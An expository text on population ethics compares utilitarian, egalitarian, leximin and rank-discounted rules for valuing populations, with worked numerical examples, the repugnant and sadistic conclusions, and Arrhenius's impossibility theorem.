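Later experiments have also given Rawls's principle little support. About 14% of subjects behaved as it requires in a veil-of-ignorance experiment by Schildberg-Hörisch (2010), and only 9% did in one by Traub and colleagues (2005). These results are fairly good evidence against the prediction that people behind a veil would care only about the worst position. They are weaker evidence against leximin, whose supporters need not rely on a veil.

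The experiments also provide little evidence for choosing between total utilitarianism and egalitarian rules, because the students chose incomes, not welfare levels. Extra money usually adds less welfare the more a person already has. If P, Q and R were lists of incomes and each person's welfare were the square root of their income, total welfare would be 15 in P, 16 in Q and about 9.5 in R, so Q would be best even under total utilitarianism. A group that sets a minimum income may therefore be trying to maximize total welfare.

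Attitudes to risk also complicate the results. Each student had a personal stake in avoiding a low payment, so a cautious, selfish student and an impartial egalitarian could vote for the same minimum. Frohlich and Oppenheimer expected a mixed principle to win partly because an earlier theoretical model had predicted it for moderately risk-averse people. Many students also worried that a high minimum would discourage work, although in most versions nobody had to work for their income. This worry doesn't arise when comparing P, Q and R, since the lists already include any effects on incentives.

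Frohlich and Oppenheimer argue that agreement reached under impartial conditions can give a principle some ethical authority. They therefore checked whether the groups' choice of a minimum income merely reflected the students' backgrounds. Under the standard conditions, 9 of the 12 Polish groups that reached agreement set a minimum income, as did all 14 North American groups, and the difference was not statistically significant. The choice is therefore less likely to be purely local, though all the participants were university students and the payments were small compared with a lifetime's income.

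But even complete agreement would not show that the popular principle is right. When the principle is applied to welfare, a minimum of 1 selects P, a minimum of 9 selects Q, and a minimum of 10 selects R. Like the rules that give absolute priority below a line, it can impose enormous losses to lift one person over the threshold. The students set their minimum without knowing which distributions were available, so they could not reconsider it after seeing such a case.

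When researchers have used questionnaires to ask students about both tyrannies, a majority have rejected them. Sakamoto takes findings like this to support a balance between the interests of majorities and minorities. They do show that people other than philosophers want to avoid both tyrannies. But the theorems show that no acyclic ranking can fully avoid both and also satisfy replication invariance, so a majority's judgments about individual cases may not be consistent with any acceptable rule.

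## How each rule values an additional person

Suppose Ann is at level 9 and Bob at 49, and a third person, Cat, could exist at 4 without affecting either of them. Her life would be worth living, though worse than theirs. The rules differ on whether (4, 9, 49) is better than (9, 49).

| Rule | (9, 49) | (4, 9, 49) | Adding Cat | Critical level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | 58 | 62 | Better | 0 |
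| Sum of square roots | 10 | 12 | Better | 0 |
| Critical-level utilitarianism, c = 5 | 48 | 47 | Worse | 5 |
| Total egalitarianism, square roots | 50 | 48 | Worse | about 5.05 |
| Total egalitarianism, Gini weights | 38 | 32 | Worse | 7.6 |
| Rank-discounted utilitarianism, β = ½, c = 0 | 16.75 | 10.4 | Worse | 24.5 |
| Average utilitarianism | 29 | 20.7 | Worse | 29 |

The last column gives the level at which Cat's existence would leave the population exactly as good as before.

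Under the first two rules, Cat adds one term and leaves the others unchanged. Her life adds value only if she is above neutrality, and the square roots affect just the amount. Critical-level utilitarianism deducts 5 for each person, so Cat contributes −1.

Total egalitarianism also counts Cat's 4 units of welfare, but it subtracts a penalty for inequality. With square roots, adding her lowers the equally distributed equivalent from 25 to 16. The three people together then have a value of 3 × 16 = 48, which is 14 less than their total welfare. Before Cat was added, the difference was 8. The penalty therefore grows by 6 while total welfare grows by 4, so the population's value falls by 2.

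Rank-discounting penalizes her more heavily. Her own life adds ½ × 4 = 2, but by taking the bottom rank she halves everyone else's weight. Ann's contribution drops from 4.5 to 2.25 and Bob's from 12.25 to about 6.1. This is why the critical level here is 24.5 although c is 0, and why *Revisiting variable-value population principles* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2022) calls c a "reference level". The paper also describes a rule due to Sider that, among people above neutrality, gives the largest weight to the best off. Under that rule Cat would rank last and leave the others' weights unchanged, so she could only add value. But with β = ½ it also ranks (1, 9) above (5, 5), which few people would accept in exchange.

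Average utilitarianism opposes Cat's existence because 4 is below 29. It would do so even if Ann and Bob were both at 29.

Rules ranging from total to average utilitarianism multiply average welfare by a weight that depends on population size. The rule is total utilitarianism if the weight is the number of people, and average utilitarianism if the weight is constant. Thomas Hurka proposed in 1983 that the value of a population whose members are equally well off should behave like the total when there are few people and like the average when there are many. Yew-Kwang Ng extended the idea to populations with unequal welfare in 1986.

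### Leximin and maximin for different sizes

Leximin compares people rank by rank, so it needs a way to handle ranks that exist in only one population. *Critical-level leximin* adds imaginary people at the critical level c to the smaller population until both are the same size, then applies ordinary leximin. If c is 0, we compare (4, 9, 49) with (0, 9, 49), and adding Cat is an improvement because 4 is more than 0. If c is 5, we compare (4, 9, 49) with (5, 9, 49), and adding her makes things worse. Ann's and Bob's levels make no difference, since they appear in both lists.

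Leximin, the most extreme of the egalitarian rules, can therefore favor adding Cat when the milder ones reject it. It gives absolute priority to the worst off among those being compared, and here that is Cat if she is added and an imaginary person at 0 if she is not. The imaginary person can also determine the result when everyone else's level changes, which has extreme consequences for large populations.

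*Leximin population ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1996) derives this rule from Hammond Equity and an axiom called Independence of the Utilities of the Dead. Under this axiom, if some people's lives are over and are the same whatever we do, their welfare should not affect how we rank our options. Suppose Ann and Bob died centuries ago. The choice to bring Cat into existence should not depend on whether their welfare levels were 9 and 49 or 2 and 3, which is a good reason to keep the critical level the same in both cases.

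Their alternative, *positional-extension leximin*, allows the critical level to vary from one population to another. Adding Cat is therefore better if the critical level for (9, 49) is below 4 and worse if it is above 4. Blackorby and his co-authors compared the two rules in their fixed-stock problem and judged critical-level leximin ethically more attractive.

It may seem natural for the critical level to rise as people become better off, so that a rich society expects more of the lives it adds. But Arlegi and Nieto (2012), in *Egalitarianism, Variable Population and Monotonic Critical Level*, prove that critical-level leximin becomes intransitive if the critical level is strictly increasing in this way. Suppose we set it at half the existing average:

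1. (5, 5) is better than (4, 100), by ordinary leximin.
2. (4, 100) is as good as (4, 26, 100), because half its average is 26.
3. (4, 26, 100) is better than (2.5, 5, 5), by ordinary leximin.
4. (2.5, 5, 5) is as good as (5, 5), because half the average of (5, 5) is 2.5.

The ranking is circular because Bob's 100 hardly affects the leximin comparison but strongly affects the critical level. Arlegi and Nieto show that a weaker version of the requirement avoids this problem.

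Someone who can't decide between a critical level of 0 and one of 5 might prefer to leave some populations unranked. A critical-range utilitarian, for instance, ranks one population above another only if it has the higher value at every critical level in some range. With a range from 0 to 5, (9, 49) and (4, 9, 49) are not comparable. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga show in *The structure of critical sets* that, under some plausible conditions, the critical levels of an incomplete ranking must form an interval, so they could not include 0 and 5 but leave out the levels between.

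Truncated leximin compares Ann and Bob in (9, 49) with Cat and Ann in (4, 9, 49), without using imaginary people. Adding Cat is worse because 4 is less than 9, and the critical level never comes into play. This would change only if Cat were at least as well off as Bob. At any lower level, she replaces him in the comparison and makes the list worse. The same holds in a population of eight billion, where adding anyone less happy than the happiest person makes the population worse. This seems much stranger than anything leximin implies about existing people.

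The corresponding version of maximin simply compares the lowest level in each population, whatever their sizes. In *population-adjusted maximin*, Zuber gives size some weight. If m is the lowest level in a population of n people, its value is

- κₙ × m, if m is above 0
- m, if m is 0 or below

where κ₁ is 1 and κₙ never falls as n rises. He derives this formula from maximin and two further assumptions. One is that for every population there is some critical level, at or above neutrality. The other is that multiplying everybody's level by the same positive number, in both of the populations we are comparing, never changes the ranking. The first assumption lets us match populations of different sizes. Perhaps three people at 5 are as good as one person at 10. By the second assumption, three people at 50 are then as good as one at 100, and so on for every positive level, so κ₃ is 2.

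If κₙ = n, adding Cat lowers the value from 2 × 9 = 18 to 3 × 4 = 12. The critical level is 6, because a population of three with a minimum of 6 also has a value of 18. As the population grows, the critical level approaches the level of the worst off. For a thousand people whose minimum is 9, it is about 8.99.

We can use the same size weights to see how much each way of measuring welfare counts against Cat. Let the weight be nᶿ, where n is the number of people, so θ = 0 gives size no importance and θ = 1 makes the weight proportional to size.

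| What we multiply by nᶿ | Adding Cat is better if θ is above |
|---|---|
| Average welfare | 0.84 |
| Equally distributed equivalent, from square roots | 1.10 |
| Equally distributed equivalent, from Gini weights | 1.42 |
| Lowest level | 2 |

Under maximin, Cat's life would count as an improvement only if doubling a population while keeping its minimum the same more than quadrupled its value.

When lives are bad, Zuber's rule depends only on the lowest level and not on population size, so adding a second person at −5 to one person at −5 makes no difference. He concedes that this is probably a fault, and repairs it with a leximin version. This version multiplies positive levels by the size weight, fills the smaller population with copies of its best-off member, or with people at 0 if nobody is above neutrality, and then applies leximin. The lone person at −5 becomes (−5, 0), which is better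 than (−5, −5). With κₙ = n, the comparison for Cat is between (18, 98, 98) and (12, 27, 147), so adding her is still worse.

### Inequality that harms nobody

In a fixed population, the Pareto condition limits how much weight egalitarians can give to inequality. But it does not favor adding Cat, because she exists in only one of the two populations and so is not better off in one than in the other. A moderate egalitarian who would never level anyone down can therefore prefer a world without her, purely because of the gap between her welfare and that of the others.

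Arrhenius (2013), in *Egalitarian Concerns and Population Change*, quotes Parfit as holding that inequality produced by mere addition does not make the outcome worse. For example, if a couple's third child will have a good life, but a less happy one than her sisters, hardly anybody would call her birth a misfortune for that reason. She has no complaint about being born, and her sisters would be no better off without her. An egalitarian could grant all this and still regret that she is worse off than her sisters, but the regret seems out of place when the only alternative is that she never exists.

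Temkin's view of inequality has the opposite implication. He measures inequality by the complaints of those who are worse off, and thinks it is worse to be worse off than two people than to be worse off than one. In (9, 49), Ann is at 9 and has a complaint of 40. Adding Cat at 4 leaves Ann's complaint unchanged and gives Cat complaints of 5 relative to Ann and 45 relative to the person at 49. Arrhenius and Mosquera report in *Positive egalitarianism reconsidered* that Temkin argues that even adding people who are all equally well off can make a population worse in terms of equality.

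There is also a more formal reason to count this inequality. Most egalitarians would rank (20, 20, 20) above (4, 9, 49), despite its slightly lower total welfare, because (4, 9, 49) is unequal. If they ignore that inequality when the alternative is (9, 49), the same gaps between the same three people count in one comparison and not in the other. No rule that gives each population a single value can do this. The exemption might still be right, since we could have made Cat better off when the alternative was (20, 20, 20) but not when it was (9, 49). But anyone who adopts it must accept that how bad a population's inequality is depends on the alternative.

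Before deciding whether the inequality is bad, an egalitarian also has to decide whether there is more of it.

| Measure of inequality | (9, 49) | (4, 9, 49) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the gaps between all pairs | 40 | 90 |
| Average gap per pair | 40 | 30 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.34 | 0.48 |

The sum of the gaps, which fits Temkin's complaints, more than doubles. The average gap falls because Cat is only 5 below Ann. These two measures always agree for populations of the same size, so they can differ only when the number of people changes.

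Arrhenius tests the measures on other cases. If we double (10, 20, 20) to (10, 10, 20, 20, 20, 20), the sum of the gaps rises from 20 to 80, the average gap falls from about 6.7 to 5.3, and the Gini coefficient stays the same. He thinks the sum is right here, because twice as many people are now at the bottom. But if we add 998 people at 20 to (10, 20), the sum rises from 10 to 9,990, although nearly everybody is now equal. Arrhenius finds the larger population better from an egalitarian point of view.

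His explanation is that equality between two people may be good in itself, beyond the mere absence of a gap. This idea is called *positive egalitarianism*. The larger population has 999 unequal pairs, but 498,501 equal ones. *Why We Should be Negative about Positive Egalitarianism* objects that, when numbers vary, the idea gives us a reason to create people whose lives are equally horrible. It also doesn't help Cat, whose existence creates two unequal pairs and no equal one.

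Arrhenius separates all these questions from whether (4, 9, 49) is worse overall, since its extra welfare might outweigh any loss of equality. Total egalitarianism gives an answer, but the answer depends on how many people are added. With square roots, adding one person at 4 lowers the value of (9, 49) from 50 to 48. Adding two such people lowers it only to 49, and adding three raises it to 51.2. With Gini weights, it takes six additional people to raise the value above its original level. As more people are added at 4, a growing share of the population is at the same level, and the added welfare eventually outweighs the loss from inequality.

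That is hard to reconcile with the reasons people give for disliking this kind of inequality. Someone who objects to adding people far worse off than everyone else would presumably object more to adding a large group than a single person. Yet under total egalitarianism, only adding the large group is acceptable. If inequality from mere addition is bad, this rule does not seem to explain why, and the case of the third child suggests that adding a single worse-off person is the least troubling form of such inequality.

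### Whether equality calls for fewer people

Most of the rules that oppose adding Cat give extra weight to the worst off, but in the example nobody could move welfare from one person to another. A planner who chooses both how many people will live and how to divide resources among them faces a different problem, so egalitarians may not generally want smaller populations.

When a fixed stock of resources is available all at once, and extra resources add less welfare the more a person has, utilitarians and egalitarians both divide the stock equally. They then choose the same number of people for a given weight on population size. Zuber therefore uses a model with two generations, in which an unequal division can produce more welfare.

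The size of the first generation is fixed, and the planner chooses r, the number of people in the next generation for each person in this one. Whatever the first generation leaves unused grows before the next one consumes it, through natural regeneration and better technology. If each person in the first generation consumes x and each person in the next consumes y, the planner must satisfy

x + r × y / (1 + g) ≤ R

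where g is the rate of growth and R is the stock of resources per member of the first generation. Consumption of 1 gives a life at the neutral level, so a stock of 100 could support the first generation at a hundred times that amount if it left nothing behind.

The planner maximizes nᶿ times a measure of welfare, provided the measure is positive. The utilitarian planner uses average welfare, and the egalitarian planner uses the lowest welfare level, as in population-adjusted maximin. So the egalitarian planner always gives everyone the same consumption. The utilitarian planner gives more to the second generation because resources go further there.

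If size has no weight, the egalitarian wants no second generation, since supporting one would take resources from the first and lower the minimum. The utilitarian may want one if growth is fast enough, because its members would be so well off that they raise the average. Zuber shows that when θ is above 0 and growth is moderate, only the utilitarian wants a second generation over an intermediate range of resources. In his numerical example, resources double between generations and welfare rises slightly more slowly than the logarithm of consumption. With θ at ½, the utilitarian wants a second generation once R is above about 1.9, and the egalitarian only once it is above about 2.6.

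The order can reverse when resources are higher. In the same example, the optimal values of r with θ at ½ are as follows.

| Resources per person, R | Utilitarian | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.05 | 0.91 |
| 50 | 15.6 | 15.7 |
| 100 | 31.8 | 31.9 |

Zuber finds that the egalitarian optimum can be larger at resource levels of 50 and 100 when θ is between about 0.2 and 0.8.

The consumption levels partly explain this. At R = 100, the egalitarian gives everyone about 5.9, while the utilitarian gives about 3.2 to each member of the first generation and 6.1 to each member of the second. Each future person therefore consumes slightly less under the egalitarian plan, so the same resources can support more of them. When the second generation is small, a stronger effect works in the other direction, because newcomers who are better off than the first generation raise the average. Adding more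 of them hardly changes the average once they make up nearly the whole population.

These differences are tiny, and they come from one simple model that has no cost of raising children and includes only one kind of egalitarian rule. They are enough to refute the claim that concern for equality always means fewer people, but not to show that it usually means more.

The weight on population size matters far more in the model than the choice between the two rules. At R = 100, raising θ from 0 to 1 increases the optimal second generation from zero to about 76 people for each person alive now, under either rule. Zuber proves that a greater weight on size never reduces the optimal population, under general conditions that cover many other economic models and ways of measuring welfare. This extends the economist Francis Edgeworth's conjecture that maximizing total welfare requires a larger population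 than maximizing average welfare. How many people there should be thus depends mainly on how much weight an egalitarian or a utilitarian gives to population size, and a commitment to equality does not determine that weight.

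## Which rules imply the repugnant conclusion, and what the others imply instead

Under total utilitarianism, a large enough population can make up for any loss of welfare per person, as long as each person's welfare stays positive. Ten billion people at level 100 have a total welfare of one trillion, so a population of more than 100 trillion people at level 0.01 is better. Different levels would change only the number of people required.

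That number need not be very large. Sakamoto (2025), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, compares ten people at 10, a decent quality of life, with 101 people at 1, who barely survive in poverty. The totals are 100 and 101, so total utilitarianism ranks the larger population higher.

Giving priority to the worse off reduces the number of people with barely good lives needed to outweigh a smaller, happier population. If we add up the square roots of welfare, ten billion people at 100 contribute 10 each and people at 0.01 contribute 0.1 each, so just over one trillion people at 0.01 are enough. Under total utilitarianism, it takes just over 100 trillion. The number is the same under total egalitarianism, because neither population contains any inequality.

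The same thing happens when a planner divides a fixed stock of resources. In Asheim and Zuber's version of that problem, welfare is consumption minus the amount a neutral life requires, and the planner adds up transformed welfare. The best level of consumption is η^(1/(η−1)) times the neutral amount, where η is above 1 and measures how strongly the rule favors the worse off. That is 2 times the neutral amount if η is 2, about 1.29 times if η is 10, and about 1.05 times if η is 100. A planner with extreme concern for the worst off therefore creates as many people as possible with lives barely above neutrality.

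### Leximin and the imaginary person

People usually blame the repugnant conclusion on adding up small amounts of welfare. Critical-level leximin adds nothing up, yet with the critical level at 0 it implies the conclusion in a more extreme form. Compare ten billion people at 100 with ten billion and one people at 0.01. The smaller population gets one imaginary person at 0:

| | Lowest level | All other levels |
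|---|---|---|
| Ten billion at 100, plus the imaginary person | 0 | 100 |
| Ten billion and one at 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Since 0.01 is more than 0, the larger population is better, even if it has only one more person and however good the lives in the smaller population are. For example, a population of two people at 0.01 is better than a population of one person at 100.

If the critical level is raised to 5, ten billion people at 100 are now better than any larger population at 0.01, but worse than ten billion and one people at 5.01. This is the *weak repugnant conclusion*, in which the larger population's lives are barely above the critical level. Critical-level utilitarianism implies it too, but requires more than 95 trillion people at 5.01, since each contributes 0.01 and the original population is worth 950 billion. Greaves points out that how bad this is depends on how good a life at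 the critical level is.

Truncated leximin uses no imaginary people, so it avoids both conclusions. It compares the ten billion people at 100 with the ten billion worst off in the larger population, and ranks the smaller population higher because 100 is more than 0.01 or 5.01. But it also ranks one person at 100.01 above ten billion people at 100. This is a *reverse repugnant conclusion*, in which a single life outranks any number of lives that are almost as good.

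Average utilitarianism has the same implication when everyone in the larger population is equally well off. Truncated leximin even ranks a single person at 9.01 above a larger population in which one person is at 9 and the rest are at 100.

### Limiting what numbers can add

Under population-adjusted maximin, a population at 0.01 ranks above ten billion people at 100 only if its size weight, κₙ, is more than 10,000 times as large. This again takes more than 100 trillion people if κₙ = n, and more than a billion billion if κₙ is the square root of n. Zuber proves that the rule avoids the repugnant conclusion exactly when the size weights never exceed some fixed number.

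Suppose κₙ = 2 − 1/n, which rises from 1 towards 2. Then no number of people at 0.01 is worth more than 0.02. The rule also avoids the reverse repugnant conclusion, since two people at 100 are worth 150 and one person at 100.01 is worth only 100.01. Bossert and colleagues explain that Hurka's variable-value rules escape the repugnant conclusion in the same way.

Rank-discounted utilitarianism doesn't have a separate weight for size. If n people are all at level w, welfare is untransformed and c is 0, their value is w × S, where

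S = β + β² + … + βⁿ

Multiplying S by β moves every term one place along, so subtracting βS from S leaves only β − βⁿ⁺¹. Therefore

S = β(1 − βⁿ) / (1 − β)

As n grows, βⁿ shrinks towards zero and S approaches β / (1 − β) without reaching it. So n people at level x are better than any number of people at level y if

(1 − βⁿ) × x ≥ y

With β at ½, one person at 100 is better than any number of people at 0.01, because the first population has a value of 50 and the second always has a value below 0.01. Ten billion people at 100 would be worse than some population at 0.01 only if β were within about a hundred-trillionth of 1.

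However, a rule avoids the repugnant conclusion as long as some populations of excellent lives are better than any number of lives barely worth living. With β at 0.99, Sakamoto's ten people at 10 have a value of about 0.956 on this scale, and 312 people at 1 are better. Eleven people at 10 have a value of about 1.047, and no number of people at 1 can be better. It is hard to believe that the eleventh person makes this much difference.

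Asheim and Zuber (2018, *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics*) study a wider class of these rules, allowing any weights that never increase from the worst off to the best off. Their result implies that, with the critical level at 0, such a rule avoids both the repugnant conclusion and its reverse exactly when the second-worst-off person has positive weight and the weights have a finite sum. Weights of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on have an infinite sum, so a rule that uses them formally implies the repugnant conclusion. But the sum grows so slowly that, for a population at 0.01 to rank above ten billion people at 100, its size would need more than 100,000 digits to write out, so nobody could ever face a choice in which this mattered.

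A drawback of limiting the value added by extra people is that one person at a high enough level of wellbeing is better than any number of people at a lower level. If κₙ = 2 − 1/n, or if β is ½, one person at 201 is better than any number of people at 100. If β is 0.99, the one person would have to be above 10,000. This is less extreme than the reverse repugnant conclusion, because the one life has to be much better than the others.

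### Adding terrible lives

In the *very repugnant conclusion*, the larger population also contains people whose lives are terrible. For any population of excellent lives and any number of terrible lives, a population made up of those terrible lives and enough lives barely worth living is better than the excellent one.

Total utilitarianism implies this as well. A billion people at −100 subtract 100 billion from the total, and another ten trillion people at 0.01 offset that loss. So a billion people at −100 and slightly more than 110 trillion at 0.01 are better than ten billion at 100. Total egalitarianism with Gini weights needs about 120 trillion, because the people at the very bottom of such a huge population count almost double. Prioritarian rules also give the terrible lives extra weight, but enough barely good lives still outweigh them.

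Critical-level leximin rejects the very repugnant conclusion. It adds imaginary people at level 0 to the smaller population, so the lowest level there is 0, compared with −100 in the larger population. Truncated leximin, population-adjusted maximin, average utilitarianism and rank-discounted utilitarianism also reject the conclusion.

Critical-level leximin deserves only limited credit for this, because it would give the same answer if the terrible lives were barely bad. With c at 0, one person at 0.01 is better than a population with ten billion people at 100 and a single person at −0.01. The rule also ranks ten billion people at −99 above one person at −100. Someone who finds the very repugnant conclusion appalling because so many people suffer will not find that ranking much better.

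### The sadistic conclusion

Several rules that avoid the repugnant conclusion imply the *sadistic conclusion*, that adding people with bad lives can be better than adding people with good ones. Sakamoto illustrates this for average utilitarianism with a population of ten people at welfare level 10. Adding one person at −1 lowers the average to 9, while adding 100 people at 1 lowers it to about 1.8. Under average utilitarianism, it is therefore better to add the person whose life is not worth living.

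Giving even a little weight to the average can make adding a bad life better than adding many lives barely worth living. *In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer 2008) considers rules that give weight to both the total and the average. Suppose we start with 100 people at 100 and add either one person at −0.01 or 10,000 people at 0.000001. The totals differ by only 0.02, but the averages are about 99 and 1. If we rank populations by the total plus a thousandth of the average, adding the bad life is better. A smaller weight on the average requires a more extreme example.

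Critical-level utilitarianism also implies the sadistic conclusion, but for a different reason. With a critical level c of 5, adding one person at −1 lowers the total value by 6, while adding two people at 1 lowers it by 8. The rule also implies what Asheim and Zuber call the *very sadistic conclusion*, that for any population of terrible lives, some population of lives worth living is worse. For example, a million people at −100 have a value of −105 million. Each person at 1 has a value of −4, so 27 million of them have a value of −108 million, which is worse.

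Raising the critical level makes the weak repugnant conclusion easier to accept but the sadistic ones harder, as Greaves notes. With c at 50, a life just above c may be very good, but 16 million people at 40 are worse than a million at −100. Blackorby and his co-authors accept the very sadistic conclusion. Huemer finds it much less plausible than the repugnant conclusion, which at least doesn't require anyone to have a bad life.

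Total egalitarianism implies both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusion. With Gini weights, ten people at 10 have a value of 100. Adding one person at −1 lowers this to 89, and adding ten people at 1 lowers it to 65, because the loss from inequality is greater than the ten lives' added wellbeing.

Rank-discounted utilitarianism also implies the sadistic conclusion, because adding people at the bottom reduces the weight of everyone above them. With β at ½, adding one person at −1 to (10, 10) gives a value of 3.25, which is higher than the 2.6 or so from adding two people at 1. But Asheim and Zuber show that this problem is limited if welfare has a maximum. With β still at ½ and a maximum of 100, adding someone at −100 is never better than adding people with lives worth living, however many are added.

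Both versions of leximin avoid the sadistic conclusion. Once we set aside the people who exist either way, the lowest level among the newcomers is negative in one case and positive in the other, and any imaginary people are at 0 or above, so adding the people with positive levels is better. Population-adjusted maximin also avoids the conclusion, but only because the conclusion requires adding people with negative levels to be strictly better. If someone is already at −100, adding a million people at −50 is exactly as good under this rule as adding a million at 50.

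Sakamoto constructs a rule that avoids both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusion while satisfying anonymity, Pareto and continuity, and approving transfers from better-off to worse-off people. The rule adds two numbers. One rises with total welfare but never exceeds a fixed limit. The other is the geometric mean of everyone's welfare (the nth root of the product of the n welfare levels), which is set to 0 if anyone is at or below neutrality.

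Suppose a population's value is the geometric mean of its members' welfare plus, when total welfare T is positive, T / (1 + T), which is always less than 1. Ten billion people at 100 then have a value of about 101, and any number of people at 0.01 have a value below 1.01. But if one person at exactly 0 joins the ten billion, the geometric mean drops to 0 and the value falls from about 101 to below 1. A world with a single person at level 1 has a value of 1.5, so it is better than this larger world. Sakamoto does not think the rule is an acceptable solution.

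The following table assumes that the critical level is the neutral level unless otherwise stated, and that the size weights in population-adjusted maximin rise at some point.

| Rule | Repugnant | Very repugnant | Reverse repugnant | Sadistic | Very sadistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Prioritarianism | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Total egalitarianism | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
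| Critical-level utilitarianism, c above 0 | Only just above c | Only just above c | No | Yes | Yes |
| Average utilitarianism | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Critical-level leximin, c = 0 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Critical-level leximin, c above 0 | Only just above c | No | No | No | No |
| Truncated leximin | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Population-adjusted maximin, unbounded weights | Yes | No | No | No | No |
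| Population-adjusted maximin, bounded weights | No | No | No | No | No |
| Rank-discounted utilitarianism | No | No | No | Yes | No |

Population-adjusted maximin with bounded weights has the fewest problems in the table. However, it often doesn't count adding bad lives as a loss, and the table has no column for this.

### Accepting the repugnant conclusion

Huemer thinks we should accept the repugnant conclusion. In his view, the intuition against it is unreliable, partly because we can't picture large numbers. The promise of a billion years of some pleasure excites us little more than the promise of a million, although it is a thousand times as long. We are also bad at compounding small amounts. Folding a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick in half fifty times would make it about 18 million miles thick, but most people guess less than a hundred feet. We may similarly underestimate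 the total value of a vast number of slightly good lives.

Sakamoto's example is a problem for this defence, because anyone can picture ten or 101 people. Someone who still thinks that ten decent lives are better than 101 lives of bare survival isn't making a mistake about large numbers. But the preference is probably weaker here, which suggests that the large numbers explain some of the reaction to Parfit's version.

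A different reply, which Parfit favored, is that the best lives contain goods that no quantity of lesser ones can replace. His example was the loss of Mozart's music. Huemer objects that Haydn is only slightly worse than Mozart, other composers are only slightly worse than Haydn, and so on down to mediocre music. If no amount of mediocre music makes up for losing Mozart, then at some step no amount of the slightly worse music makes up for losing the slightly better music. This is a strong objection, but it doesn't show that welfare adds up in the way total utilitarians think. Rank-discounted utilitarianism has no such break between neighboring welfare levels, yet it still limits how much value extra people can add.

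Huemer also suspects that we compare the two populations by asking which we would rather live in, and so ignore the people who would exist only in the larger one. The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö suggests comparing the certainty of a life barely worth living with a small chance of an excellent life and otherwise no life at all. With ten billion people at 100 and 100 trillion at 0.01, the chance is one in 10,000. This comparison is fairer, but it may not help the defence much, because a life at 0.01 is worth so little that many people might take the gamble.

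The other main defence is that we may misjudge what a life "barely worth living" is like. Huemer notes that it is hard to weigh all the good and bad things in a realistic life, so we could easily mistake a life at welfare level −1 for one at 2. Imagining a simpler life doesn't solve the problem. If we picture someone who feels nothing but mild, constant pleasure, we may think of how bored we would be, though by assumption this person isn't bored. Our negative reaction may therefore be to a life below neutrality.

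Tännsjö and Jesper Ryberg suggest that even privileged people in rich countries typically have lives only barely worth living. If so, people in the larger population might be no worse off than many readers. Petersen, in *On the Repugnance of the Repugnant Conclusion*, objects that this claim about privileged people is controversial and that Tännsjö addresses the wrong comparison, because even if a world of lives like ours isn't repugnant in itself, it could still be worse than a world where everyone's life is far better.

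If barely good lives are hard to recognize, aiming for them would be dangerous. A hundred trillion people with a welfare of 0.01 each have a total welfare of one trillion, but if the planner has overestimated each person's welfare by 0.02, the total is minus one trillion. A total utilitarian can therefore accept the repugnant conclusion and still have a strong reason never to act on it.

These defences give much less support to critical-level leximin. With c at 0, it ranks two people at 0.01 above one person at 100. This comparison involves no large number that we might misjudge, and even if a life at 0.01 is better than it sounds, two such lives contain very little welfare compared with one life at 100.

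## Why no rule satisfies every intuition about population

Population-adjusted maximin with bounded size weights avoids all five conclusions in the last table, but Parfit's mere addition argument gives a reason to doubt that a longer search would find a rule with no serious faults.

Suppose ten people are at level 100, and we could raise each of them to 101 while also creating ten more people at level 1, whose lives are worth living. Everyone who would exist anyway gains, so the change doesn't seem to make things worse. A population of twenty people all at 60 is perfectly equal and has a total of 1,200 instead of 1,020, so it seems better than the unequal one. By transitivity, twenty people at 60 are better than ten at 100.

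If we keep raising everyone by 1, doubling the population by adding people at 1, and then moving everyone to the same level above the average, we get 40 people at 36, 80 at 22, 160 at 13 and 320 at 8. With smaller raises and newcomers closer to neutrality, we can reach any level above neutrality, however low. We can also reach a low level in one round. Ten people at 101 and a thousand at 1 have a total of 2,010, while 1,010 people at 2 have a total of 2,020 and are all equally well off, so the second population seems better.

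In Parfit's version, the original ten stay at 100. Arrhenius (1999) reports in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions* that Parfit later had doubts about that step when the added people are much worse off than the rest. Raising the original ten to 101 makes the step harder to reject.

### Arrhenius's theorem

Arrhenius turned this argument into the second of six impossibility theorems. Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, gives a short proof. Slightly simplified, the conditions are:

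- *Quality.* Some population of excellent lives is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living.
- *Dominance Addition.* If we raise everyone in a population of equally well-off people and add people with lives worth living, the result is at least as good as before.
- *Inequality Aversion.* Take any number of people at a high level. If enough others are at a low level, moving everybody to a given level in between is at least as good as leaving them where they are.
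- *Egalitarian Dominance.* If two populations have the same size and everyone within each is equally well off, the one at the higher level is better.

Let 100 be the welfare level of an excellent life, and let 1, 2 and 3 be the levels of lives barely worth living. Quality implies that, for some number m, a population of m people at 100 is at least as good as a population of any size at 3.

1. By Dominance Addition, m people at 101 and C people at 1 are at least as good as m people at 100, whatever C is.
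2. By Inequality Aversion, if C is large enough, m + C people at 2 are at least as good as m at 101 and C at 1.
3. By Egalitarian Dominance, m + C people at 3 are better than m + C people at 2.
4. By transitivity, m + C people at 3 are better than m people at 100, which contradicts Quality.

The proof uses only the order of welfare levels and never adds them up, so switching to leximin, which also needs only that order, does not avoid the impossibility. The proof also does not assume completeness, the condition that any two populations can be compared.

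Every rule must therefore violate at least one condition. All the rules in the table below satisfy Egalitarian Dominance and Inequality Aversion, so each violates Quality or Dominance Addition. The table shows the values each rule assigns, except for the two versions of leximin, where it shows the lowest levels they compare.

| Rule | Ten at 100 | Ten at 101 and ten at 1 | Gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
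| Total utilitarianism | 1,000 | 1,020 | Quality |
| Sum of square roots | 100 | 110.5 | Quality |
| Critical-level leximin, c = 0 | 0 | 1 | Quality |
| Total egalitarianism, Gini weights | 1,000 | 520 | Both |
| Critical-level utilitarianism, c = 5 | 950 | 920 | Dominance Addition |
| Average utilitarianism | 100 | 51 | Dominance Addition |
| Truncated leximin | 100 | 1 | Dominance Addition |
| Rank-discounted utilitarianism, β = ½, c = 0 | 99.9 | 1.1 | Dominance Addition |
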